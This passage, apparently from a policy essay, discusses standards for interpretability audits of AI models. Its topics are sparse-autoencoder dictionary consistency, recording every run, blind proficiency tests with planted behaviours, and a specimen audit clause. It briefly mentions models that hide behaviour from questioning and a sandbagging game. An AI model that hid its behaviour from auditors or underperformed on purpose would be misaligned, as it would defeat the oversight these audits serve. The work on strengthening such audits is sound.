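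If auditors could choose any method, they might stop using interpretability, since the best tool in *AuditBench* was a black-box one. That would be reasonable for behaviours that black-box tools detect, but if the qualifying test covered only those behaviours, auditors would have no reason to develop methods for the rest. The test would need to include some models that hide their behaviour from ordinary questioning.

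### Disclosing every run

The least demanding standard leaves every choice to the auditor and requires only a complete record of the seeds, settings, training text and all runs, including failed ones. The record lets readers work out why two verdicts differ and lets another team repeat the work, but it doesn't make verdicts agree. Keeping it takes little effort compared with training a dictionary.

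Failed runs are the most important part of the record. An auditor who tried all 15 of Kendiukhov's dictionaries could publish the best result, 74.7 percent, and omit the rest without stating anything false. The median was 52.2 percent, so a second auditor who trained one dictionary would probably get a much weaker result and might conclude that the first had made a mistake.

Samwald and colleagues already ask for some of this. Companies must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks, describe how they ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must also keep track of their key decisions. But a company could decide that a dictionary in which it found nothing was not relevant. Auditors could prevent this by logging each run before it starts, as medical researchers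 do when they register clinical trials, though a developer with spare computing power could still train dictionaries without logging them.

A standard that only requires disclosure sets no criterion for passing. A developer could comply fully by publishing every seed and setting of an audit that had no chance of finding the problem.

### How early to write a standard

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely when they design new kinds of SAE or publish dictionaries for others to use. They accept that longer training or a wider search of settings may be a better use of the budget in a single applied study, but they would then treat the missing consistency score as a limitation. An audit is usually a single applied study, but the case for reporting consistency is stronger there because wrongly clearing a model can do far more harm than publishing a wrong research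 result.

Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical about dictionaries, and regard an SAE's features as a useful way to break down activations rather than a full list of what the model represents. Song and colleagues expect better training to make dictionaries much more consistent, while Paulo and Belrose don't expect them to converge on one universal set. This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. People who doubt that any dictionary is complete have even more reason to want its consistency reported, and neither position justifies reporting a feature as absent after searching a single dictionary.

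Lan and colleagues want researchers to write the guidelines themselves and keep revising them on an open platform, where anyone could post replications, failed experiments and criticism. They want the requirements to be minimal and to guide auditors without becoming a definitive checklist, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They think nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested and improved it, but they want the work to begin now because they think the field has enough experience to start agreeing on good practice.

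One recommended check, which is ready for use, is to run a method on a meaningless baseline, such as a random model, and confirm that its results get worse. In experiments on SAEs, label scores often failed this kind of check, which supports using it.

A standard may also be worth setting before the science is settled. Six companies are due to have external auditors by the end of 2026, and no published experiment shows how often two interpretability audits of the same model agree. Without a shared rule, each auditor will invent a procedure, and nobody will be able to compare the reports. Auditors also have little reason to pay for a comparison that might embarrass them. Requiring them to take part in one would produce the evidence needed to improve the standard.

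Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from another field that supports a modest version of this argument. MIAME, a set of rules for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, specifies the minimum that researchers must report so that others can interpret and compare their results. These rules resemble the disclosure design much more than a fixed procedure.

Premature rules can also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

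Interpretability methods also change quickly. An auditing standard written in 2024 would probably have centred on SAEs, but Google DeepMind deprioritised fundamental SAE research the following year, and in *AuditBench* SAEs provided little benefit overall. A fixed procedure could also conflict with the EU Code, which requires evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art" and defines that as going beyond best practice. The Code's drafters want the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology develops, and a standard for interpretability would need similarly regular revision.

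On present evidence, it makes sense to standardise disclosure and auditor testing first. If those rules prove poor, people can easily correct them, and the records will still be useful. But a mistake in a compulsory SAE procedure could lead every auditor to clear the same unsafe models.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any existing standard. It combines parts of four of the designs and leaves out the shared dictionary. Capital letters stand for values that nobody can yet justify.

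A standard could set the following rules. Within the past M months, the auditor must have found at least D percent of the planted behaviours in a blind proficiency test and wrongly flagged at most F percent of the clean models. The developer must submit the model's final weights before an independent body draws the random seeds. An auditor who uses SAEs must train at least K dictionaries from those seeds and register every run before it starts. The auditor may report that an internal feature influences a behaviour only if intervening on that feature changes the behaviour by at least T percentage points, measured on prompts that were not used to find the feature. The auditor must report any result within G points of T as inconclusive. An auditor who finds no such feature must report it as "not found", never as "absent", and must give the number of dictionaries searched and the lowest reappearance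 probability at which the search had a 95 percent chance of success. The auditor must disclose all seeds, settings and runs, including failed runs. For at least one model in every N, a second auditor must repeat the audit with new seeds and without seeing the first report, and both auditors must publish their verdicts.

Two auditors who followed this clause could still disagree. Because the clause limits what they may claim, their disagreements would more often be between "found" and "not found", which can both be true if the auditors searched differently. The clause also makes disagreements public, so others can count them.

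An unsafe model could still pass, because an auditor will honestly report "not found" if nothing they try triggers the dangerous behaviour or reveals the feature behind it. A regulator would have to decide how much weight to give such a report, and the proficiency results in the first paragraph would be the best guide.

| Value | Closest evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| D, detection rate | 58% for one agent with its best tool in *AuditBench* | Results from several teams, and on behaviours that nobody planted |
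| F, false-alarm rate | One team flagged all three honest models in a sandbagging game | A test with enough clean models |
| K, dictionaries | 45 for a 90% chance of finding a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.05 | The reappearance probability of features behind dangerous behaviour in large models |
| T and G, size of effect and inconclusive range | A standard deviation of about 10 points across three seeds in an astronomy model | Repeated interventions on safety-relevant behaviour in language models |
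| M, months between tests | None | How quickly an auditor's detection rate changes as models change |
| N, share of audits repeated | None | How much verdicts vary between teams |

An interlaboratory study with planted and clean models could supply first estimates of D, F and N. To estimate K, researchers would instead need to train dozens of dictionaries on a large model with a known dangerous behaviour and count how many contain a feature that controls it. The largest published count of this kind, with 96 dictionaries, used GPT-2 and measured how often ordinary features recurred.
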